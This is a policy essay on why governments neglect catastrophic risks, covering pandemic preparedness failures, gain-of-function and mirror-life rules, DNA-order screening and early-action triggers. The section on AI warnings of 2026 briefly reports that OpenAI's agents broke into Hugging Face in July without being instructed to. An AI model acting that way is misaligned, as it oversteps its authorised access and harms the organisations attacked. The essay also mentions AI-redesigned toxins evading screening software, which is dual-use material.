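Critics of spending on catastrophic risks often object that a large enough disaster can justify any expense, however unlikely it is. Expected-value calculations are open to this objection. Suppose a lobbyist wants the $2 billion programme but can claim only a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of disaster. The programme still breaks even if he claims that the disaster would cause a loss of $10 quintillion, over 80,000 times the world's annual output. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over the wallet.

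The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to justify spending money on anything else. But a person can care about future generations and still doubt that anyone can measure such a small change in risk.

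One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The 18th-century French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man in his fifties would die within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the threshold then depends on the length of time considered. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day has about a 3.6% chance of happening each year, so a government that looked only at the daily chance would ignore a serious risk.

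It is better to ask what evidence supports the probability and whether the estimate would change if the claimed harm were smaller. The lobbyist had no evidence for his one in a billion, and he could raise the loss as high as he needed. The probabilities in the pandemic debate are much higher and have at least some evidence behind them. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. That is above the invented programme's break-even point, though an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost much less than $5 trillion.

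Very small probabilities also make it hard to know whether a programme helps at all. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1.5%, a programme that cuts the risk by a fifth removes 0.3 percentage points, and its own accidents would need a 0.3% yearly chance of starting the pandemic to cancel that out. If the yearly chance is one in a billion, the same cut removes 2 chances in 10 billion. A new laboratory with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of starting the pandemic by accident would then add five times as much risk as the programme removed.

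## Why warnings so often fail to produce action

A government can estimate a danger well, know how much protection is worth buying and still do nothing. Scholars have studied such failures mostly through surprise attacks, and they disagree about why warnings fail. Better analysts would help if important clues are being overlooked, but they would change very little if leaders see the clues and don't believe them.

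### Four explanations

In September 1941 Japan asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships were in each. American codebreakers had read the message by mid-October, nearly two months before the attack. But Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and other intercepted messages pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, so the Honolulu message was a less obvious warning then than it looks now.

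In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called clues to the real danger "signals" and irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but could pick them out only after the attack, when they knew what to look for. People also interpret clues to fit what they expect. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned the army's commander in Hawaii that Japan might attack at any moment. He was more worried about sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

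The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is usually ambiguous and leaders interpret it according to what they already believe. More evidence may only add to the ambiguity. He also pointed out that every reform has drawbacks. For example, an agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will start to discount its warnings. Betts thought governments could improve their record a little, but should also plan for surprise.

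His argument is hard to disprove, because after almost any failure someone can find a leader's belief to blame. Some warnings also work. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. They suspected that this was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. To check, they had the base radio that its fresh-water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his codebreakers and sent his aircraft carriers to wait near the island.

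In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence successes like Midway with failures like Pearl Harbor. He concluded that leaders rarely act on broad strategic warnings, and that prevention usually takes specific intelligence and a leader receptive to it. This makes an engineered pandemic harder to prevent, because officials may get no specific warning until people fall ill.

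Warnings do sometimes produce action. In 2005 President George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 flu pandemic and told his staff that the country needed a plan. That November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, although nobody had told him when or where one would start. Bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how much political damage poor preparation can do.

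*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines experts who were right but were ignored. Clarke and Eddy call them Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. One was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who told American regulators from 2000 onwards that the investor Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Clarke and Eddy found that such people are typically respected specialists who rely on data, and that some are abrasive. The disasters they predict have often never happened before, and it may be unclear whose job it is to respond.

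Clarke and Eddy picked their cases knowing who had been right, and plenty of abrasive people with data are wrong. Suppose one serious warning in twenty is correct, and the description fits 90% of the people who give correct warnings and 45% of those who give mistaken ones. Someone who fits it then has less than a 10% chance of being right. Clarke and Eddy's list is therefore more useful for finding out why a leader is resisting a warning than for deciding whether to believe it.

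### Why ignoring alarms can look sensible

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A warning system raises the alarm in 90% of the years when the disaster is coming and in 5% of the years when it isn't. Over 1,000 years, we would expect 10 disasters, 9 correct alarms and 49.5 false alarms (5% of the other 990 years). That is 5.5 false alarms for each correct one, so an official who dismissed every alarm would be right about 85% of the time.

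The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | True alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms per true one | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 15% |
| System detects every disaster | 10 | 49.5 | 5 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 48% |
| Disaster has a 0.1% yearly chance | 0.9 | 50 | 55.5 | 2% |

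Perfect detection barely helps, because nearly all the errors are false alarms in the many years when nothing happens. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but a system that warns less readily will usually miss more disasters too.

Whether officials should ignore the alarms depends on what it costs to respond. Suppose that emergency measures would cut the loss from the invented $5 trillion pandemic by a fifth, or $1 trillion, if officials took them at every alarm. There are 6.5 alarms in total for each true one. At $20 billion per alarm, officials would spend $130 billion to save $1 trillion, so they should respond every time. At $200 billion per alarm, they would spend $1.3 trillion, more than they would save, so they would do better to wait for more evidence.

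If each alarm is 18 times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, two independent alarms would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to about 77%. Real alarms are often not fully independent, because two agencies may be relying on the same intercepted message or the same hospital.

An official has less incentive to act on a warning than the government as a whole. A minister who serves four years has about an 18% chance of facing at least one false alarm and less than a 4% chance of facing a true one. If she responds to a false alarm, everyone can see what she spent. American officials learned this in 1976, when they vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Ministers also deal with many dangers at once. If each of the 87 risks in Britain's National Risk Register had a warning system like the one in the example, ministers would get about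 four false alarms a year.

Heather Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into covid, described the same problem with disease in her *Module 1 report* (2024). She noted that closer surveillance for new infections naturally produces more false alarms, and that too many of them make people cynical about the real ones. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 had a similar effect. It was real but mild, and the UK recorded 457 deaths and left much of its stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment unused. Hallett concluded that the experience had given the country's governments a false sense of security.

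### What voters reward

Politicians may also neglect preparation because it wins them few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each of about 3,100 counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but on average gave it no credit for preparation, such as flood protection or training for firefighters.

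They also estimated that an average dollar spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. If this is right, voters were rewarding presidents for the less useful kind of spending. The estimate covers natural disasters that happen fairly often somewhere in the United States, so we can't use it to predict what a dollar of pandemic preparation would save. It is also an average, and the next dollar might go to a less useful project.

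Healy and Malhotra offered several possible reasons for the voters' behaviour, which they didn't try to separate. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, while a flood wall protects everyone. Relief is also more compelling on television. The benefits of preparation may come years later, when another party is in power, and nobody can see a flood that the wall prevented. Living with danger doesn't seem to change people's minds much, since Americans in places prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing to pay for preparation than other Americans.

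Later research is more favorable to voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparation, and estimates that each extra dollar spent on it prevents between $4 and $15 in damage. People may support preparation when asked about it but still not think of it when they vote. But if the 2035 Initiative is right, politicians neglect preparation partly because they misjudge what voters want, and showing them the evidence could correct that.

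### What Britain knew before covid

British officials had plenty of warning about coronaviruses. SARS reached the UK in 2003 but caused only one confirmed case. That year, the virologist Philip Mortimer warned against assuming it was gone for good, and said quick fixes would not give the country the laboratories it needed. In 2017 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research. An expert on disease surveillance told Hallett's inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

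In February 2016 health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts, in an exercise called Alice. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea's experience and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials did not complete the briefing paper or the comparison.

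In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the response to a flu pandemic in its seventh week. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and killed between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

The report on the exercise listed 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of the written plans. The report concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

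This warning reached the top of the government. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a ministerial committee that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. But according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting referred to the report's central conclusion. The committee asked officials to set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and never met again.

The board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies reported that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while many of the same officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 officials had completed work on only 8 of the 22 lessons. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board reassuring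 because it had the resources to do the work.

Some ministers defended the change in priorities. Oliver Dowden said that planning for a no-deal exit had made the government "match fit" for covid, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Officials also learned more about supply chains and stockpiled more medicines as a result of the planning. But Hallett pointed out that the board was already going to miss its deadline. She also heard that emergencies had forced officials to change their priorities at least 32 times since 2009, so the no-deal planning was an extreme case of a common problem.

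Wohlstetter's theory doesn't explain what happened after Cygnus, because officials had a clear report and a list of what to fix. Betts's theory doesn't fit very well either, since the prime minister agreed that the danger was real. Dahl's fits better. Britain was originally due to leave the European Union on 29 March 2019, but nobody knew when a pandemic would come, so every week officials had a good reason to put off preparing for one.

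### Planning for the wrong disease

Completing the work on flu would have helped, particularly in hospitals and care homes, but would have left a large gap. Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It was reasonable to put flu first, since the chief medical officer still considered it the biggest predictable danger from disease, but it was a mistake to plan for hardly anything else on a large scale. Four English treatment centres for dangerous new airborne infections routinely had two beds each. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned to test and trace a few hundred people at most.

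The focus on flu also affected what planners thought was possible. Experts told the inquiry that South Korea and Taiwan believed they could stop a virus from spreading with enough testing, contact tracing and isolation. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had started to study quarantine in East Asia but paused the work to save staff time. When covid came, they had to build a testing and tracing system from almost nothing.

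Many witnesses blamed groupthink for this, including the former prime minister David Cameron and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Others, including Jenny Harries, who ran the agency that replaced Public Health England, rejected that explanation. Hallett decided that groupthink was at least partly responsible. She said officials had agreed, wrongly, that the UK was well prepared, that planning for flu would be enough for any pandemic, and that they didn't need to work out beforehand how well measures such as social distancing would work.

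Outside praise made the first belief easier to hold. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness, placed the UK second overall and first for its ability to respond quickly to an epidemic.

Besides groupthink, a simpler explanation is that advisers may all have had private doubts about the flu plan but no occasion to discuss them. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee that advised the government about new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials had filled its agenda with tasks, so members had no time to think about the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired the committee from 2014 to 2017, thought it was right for advisers to answer only the questions they received. Telling advisers to think more independently would not create occasions to discuss their doubts, but giving them time to choose their own questions might, and Whitty suggested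 a fifth of their time.

Betts's explanation fits this case much better than it fits the unfinished work on flu. British officials knew about SARS and MERS but interpreted both as small outbreaks that hospitals could contain, because that had been Britain's experience. South Korea and Taiwan had suffered far more from these diseases, and in early 2020 they responded quickly to much the same news from China. Their leaders were receptive to a specific warning, as Dahl's theory requires, but apparently because earlier outbreaks had hurt their countries.

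Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body to advise on emergencies. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she gave the UK's four governments six months to respond and published an update on their responses on 17 January 2025. The UK government promised a national exercise that year, and later promised more money under its new pandemic strategy. It has been slower to change how it assesses risks. Hallett wanted officials to rely less on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger, but the 2026 National Risk Register still uses one.

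Better preparation would not have made Britain safe from covid. Hallett agreed with experts that nobody could reasonably have expected the country to be fully ready for an unknown disease on that scale. But some of the neglected work was very cheap. From 2009 to January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and can start as soon as an outbreak begins. A shortage of money therefore can't be the whole explanation for the neglect.

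### The American rehearsal

The United States had similar warnings, including the National Intelligence Council's 2008 report *Global Trends 2025*, which described a pandemic of a new respiratory illness and named a SARS-like coronavirus as one possible cause. It was a good strategic warning, published more than eleven years before COVID-19, but it gave nobody a reason to act in any particular year.

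The US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals responded to an imaginary flu virus that tourists had brought from China to Chicago. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

A draft report that October described confusion over whether the health department or the emergency management agency was in charge. States didn't know which federal body to ask for equipment, and cities made different decisions about closing schools. The country couldn't quickly make enough masks, needles and other supplies, because much of the production was abroad. The health department didn't publish the draft, and most Americans learned about the exercise from the New York Times in March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of masks.

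Officials had only about three months between the draft and the first American covid case, too little time to build a mask factory. But the federal government had distributed tens of millions of high-quality masks from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them. The exercise mostly confirmed a shortage that people in the health department had known about for a decade.

In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023), Dahl argues that governments needed specific warnings, shared quickly with leaders willing to act, and that years of general predictions were not enough. The Crimson Contagion exercise suggests that this standard may be too demanding for a pandemic. By the time officials had a specific warning in January 2020, it was too late to fix most of the problems the exercise had identified.

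### The AI warnings of 2026

American leaders had heard general warnings about AI for years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". In 2026 the intelligence agencies told Congress in their annual threat assessment that humans must keep control of AI systems. Neither statement gave members of Congress much to act on.

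The warnings became more concrete that spring, when Anthropic told officials and the public how good its Mythos model was at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Leaders had some reason to be wary, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. AI companies had also raised doubtful alarms before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that was very weak by later standards, because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

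President Trump's administration was preparing an order on AI at the time, but he called it off in May. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) noted that people could have seen the order as government screening of commercial models, a big change in policy. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that week that the president wanted to win the AI race against every other country. He said the administration also wanted to protect people and was working with the companies on security. In June, Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

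On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the agencies predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

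The agencies gave organisations practical advice, such as fixing known flaws faster, disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, replacing software its makers no longer support and rehearsing for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* pointed out that the agencies cited no secret evidence for their prediction, so a sceptical executive had to take it largely on trust.

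This warning was still more useful than most because it gave a rough date and went to company leaders who could follow the advice without waiting for a new law. But it named no attacker or target, so it was strategic in Dahl's terms.

The agencies published their statement less than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it discussed only people who use AI to attack, and nobody had told the agents to break in. British planners made a similar mistake before covid, when they expected a pandemic but prepared for the wrong virus. Some of the agencies' advice, such as limiting access to important systems, would help whether or not a person ordered the attack.

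By September, the government had a real incident to learn from. In the middle of that month, Trump told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He acknowledged that "we have to be careful" but said this didn't mean stopping an industry. He also compared data centres to oil as a source of wealth for the next 20 to 25 years.

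His administration nevertheless set up a task force, which adopted its charter in October. At a November meeting, its members discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but according to IBTimes UK they announced no mandatory reporting requirements.

The president's remark and the task force can be reconciled, because he was dismissing the idea that AI would take over the world, while his advisers were dealing with break-ins that had already happened. Dahl's theory explains why the task force started with cyber attacks, since it had specific incidents to study and could name the people who needed to act. The theory doesn't explain why the July break-in didn't change the president's mind about the larger danger. Betts's theory explains this better, because Trump already believed that AI would bring wealth and that the United States had to win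 a race, so he could treat the incident as a security problem to fix while the race continued.

Clarke and Eddy would add that a warning of an AI takeover is easy to dismiss because such a takeover has never happened and sounds like science fiction. Unfounded warnings are easy to dismiss for the same reasons. False reports played a smaller part, though their role may grow. When people blamed superintelligence for ordinary computer failures in November, they gave officials another reason to doubt the next report.

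Lack of public concern is a weaker explanation for inaction. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 57% of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% said he had handled it well. The poll doesn't show whether anyone's vote depended on his handling of AI, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters might give a president little credit for preventing an AI disaster. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the same warnings will soon reach committee chairs who may be more willing to act on them.

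## Acting before harm is visible

A leader who believes a warning still has to decide how early to act. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology, argued that a government can steer a technology easily early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

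*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a technology usually become evident only after people have built it, put it to use and expanded it. For example, a British royal commission that reported on cars in 1906 paid a lot of attention to the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen smog or lead poisoning from petrol, and by the time researchers had established those harms, whole cities depended on cars.

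Collingridge advised choosing options whose mistakes are quick to discover and inexpensive to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people who cite the dilemma often overlook this advice. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Many small power stations have a lower control cost than a few enormous ones, because an operator can close a small one without losing much. He also warned that competition between firms or countries narrows the options, since everyone tries to get ahead on the same path instead of exploring others.

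This is good advice when people can survive the mistake. It helps much less once a virus has spread around the world, so biologists have sometimes tried to stop work before anyone was hurt.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group of leading American scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next.

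The participants agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an ordinary laboratory bench. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they could not live outside the laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the institutions it funded.

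The feared accidents did not happen, though the precautions may have prevented them. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, and still no disasters followed, so most of the experiments were probably less dangerous than the scientists had feared.

Asilomar had several advantages that later efforts lacked. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, no industry had yet invested in it, and the halt was temporary. But the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, although the Soviet Union had by then set up Biopreparat, so the agreement did not address those most likely to cause deliberate harm.

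The guidelines lasted much longer than the fears behind them, an example of how rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing the guidelines, which were nearly 50 years old, with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

After the dispute over research on bird flu that spread between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as the start of a series of American policies. The government's own pause on funding lasted from October 2014 to December 2017.

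A review process replaced it. Before the health department funded an experiment likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, a committee had to weigh the risks and benefits. Very few projects reached the committee. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) warned that the emphasis on pathogens with both properties could cause officials to overlook other research with pandemic potential. The U.S. Government issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order replacing it. Under the order, new restrictions were due within months. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadlines had passed without any.

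The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could do serious damage to society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it to resist drugs or avoid detection, and bringing back an extinct one. An independent board must review any experiment that might produce such an outcome, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. A researcher who discovers that current work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for biology for up to five years.

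NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to hold back work on infectious diseases. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect or treat illness.

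Defining the ban by outcomes means that officials don't need a complete list of dangerous pathogens. But scientists must predict what an experiment will do, and the ban only requires experts to expect a "non-trivial" likelihood of those outcomes, which the policy doesn't quantify. The scientist who wants the grant makes the first judgement. The independent board may check up to a quarter of the cases where scientists say the rules don't apply, which should discourage the most careless answers.

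The ban is also tied to federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, and federal policy mostly leaves out privately funded work. A company that takes no federal research money can ignore most of the new policy unless it handles a biological agent regulated under separate laws.

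### Checking orders for DNA

Governments can also act early at the point where laboratories buy synthetic DNA, because many dangerous projects would have to buy it. Most laboratories order it from specialist suppliers. A careful supplier checks who the customer is and compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If software finds a match, an employee asks why the customer wants that sequence. Nearly all orders are ordinary and go through as usual.

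The US government has published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders since 2010 and more recently tied it to federal research money. Voluntary screening is weak because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

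In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that codes for them. The team worked with suppliers to fix the software before publishing, and the improved version caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been toxic.

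Screening still looks like one of the better early measures. It delays few honest customers, officials can change the list of sequences at any time, and nobody has to predict who will attack or with which virus. It may also become harder to introduce. Some laboratories already own benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, and as these improve, fewer orders will go through suppliers. A legislature can regulate a few dozen companies more easily than thousands of machines, though it could require manufacturers to build screening into them. A bipartisan bill on screening has been in the US Senate since January 2026 without advancing.

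### Mirror organisms

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make the reversed versions, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* against doing so. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it. However, it would find fewer nutrients that it could use, according to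 *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times. The researchers estimated that the ability to build one was at least a decade away.

Several of the scientists warning about mirror bacteria had wanted to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala and John Glass began working towards one around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain that they now think the work should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. Their change of mind carries some weight because it goes against their earlier professional interest.

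The Carnegie Endowment considers mirror bacteria an unusually easy case for early action. When scientists raised the alarm about nuclear weapons, the technology already existed and gave its owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria don't exist and appear to offer few benefits. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments can't wait for signs of trouble, because there may be few and containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. But they also expect that some people might still try to create mirror life because they reject the warning, think they can control the organism or want a weapon.

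The scientific case is less settled than the policy case. One immunologist told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the 2024 warning included too little about how the immune system could respond and how many drugs might work. At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing, and another said that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from ever reproducing.

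Participants also discussed where research should stop. One suggested that a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery with which cells make proteins, might be a red line because it could open a path to a self-copying organism. Others thought large obstacles to such an organism could remain even after a mirror ribosome was built. Stopping earlier gives more protection but gives up more potential benefits, since a mirror ribosome could also be a convenient way to produce mirror drugs.

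The response so far consists mostly of statements. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that signatories at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it to be safe, and that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

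Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* on 31 July 2026 that governments had not yet articulated policy responses. This was slightly out of date, because the American research policy made public three days earlier includes a footnote banning federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, called the footnote excellent. But it does not mention ribosomes, and it does not bind anyone who works without American public money. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start with China and the other scientific powers, and to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is trying.

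### The epidemic that never came

Early action can also go badly wrong. In early 1976 a soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught the same virus. It resembled the one scientists associated with the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. Experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic apparently ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody gave the president a figure.

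Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. No epidemic had appeared, but doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the programme. Later research found roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in total.

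A rough calculation suggests that the original decision was not foolish, even when it includes a vaccine risk that nobody knew about in March. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,150 extra cases of the syndrome and, if one patient in twenty died, about 108 deaths. Suppose an epidemic would have killed 100,000 people and the vaccine would have saved half of them. The programme would then prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of an epidemic was above about 0.2%, and the lowest expert estimate was ten times that. By the autumn, though, months had passed without an outbreak anywhere, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. An epidemic had become much less likely, but the programme had not changed.

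Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, reviewed the affair for the next administration and published their findings in 1978. They criticised the experts for being too confident in theories built on thin evidence and for pushing their political superiors towards one answer. They also thought officials had decided more than they needed to in the spring. Officials had to order the vaccine then because flu vaccine takes months to make, but they could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject it, and kept the doses in storage if no outbreak came.

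One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, had suggested something like this when he asked his colleagues what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. They never worked out an answer, so nobody could say when the programme should have changed course.

### What a trigger needs

Officials can answer Alexander's question in advance by setting a trigger, an observable threshold that starts or stops a planned action when crossed. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) describes how his team used one in 2023, when bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. The team had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person spread as the sign of an emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms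 with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise and told the adviser to wait.

A usable trigger specifies what people will measure, who will measure it, what they will do if it crosses the line, and who can waive that action. Three current examples fill in these parts differently:

| Example | Measurement | Who measures | Action | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research policy of 2026 | Whether work may produce one of seven dangerous outcomes | The scientist, then her institution | Stop work and report within 24 hours | Federal officials, by revising the policy |
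| OpenAI's safety framework of 2025 | What a model can do in tests | OpenAI | Add safeguards before release or during development | OpenAI's leaders |
| Thames flood plan | Ten indicators, including sea level | The Environment Agency | Bring building work forward or delay it | The agency and the ministers who fund it |

Panjabi proposes three similar triggers for AI and biology. If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models with simulated attacks before release. If an AI-designed dangerous sequence turns up in a DNA order or at an automated laboratory, biological design tools should watermark their output so that investigators can trace it. If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers and at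 laboratories that customers operate remotely, as well as for benchtop machines.

The events are well chosen, because each would show that AI was helping people turn written instructions into a physical pathogen. But several of the actions should come before the events that trigger them. Officials would probably need independent testing to discover that an untrained person had managed an expert's task, and a supplier might not know that AI had designed a sequence unless the tool had already marked it. The third event is also vague, though researchers could make it measurable by repeating Active Site's trial of novices. A government could announce, for example, that screening will become compulsory if participants with AI succeed at five times the rate of those without it.

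### AI companies' thresholds

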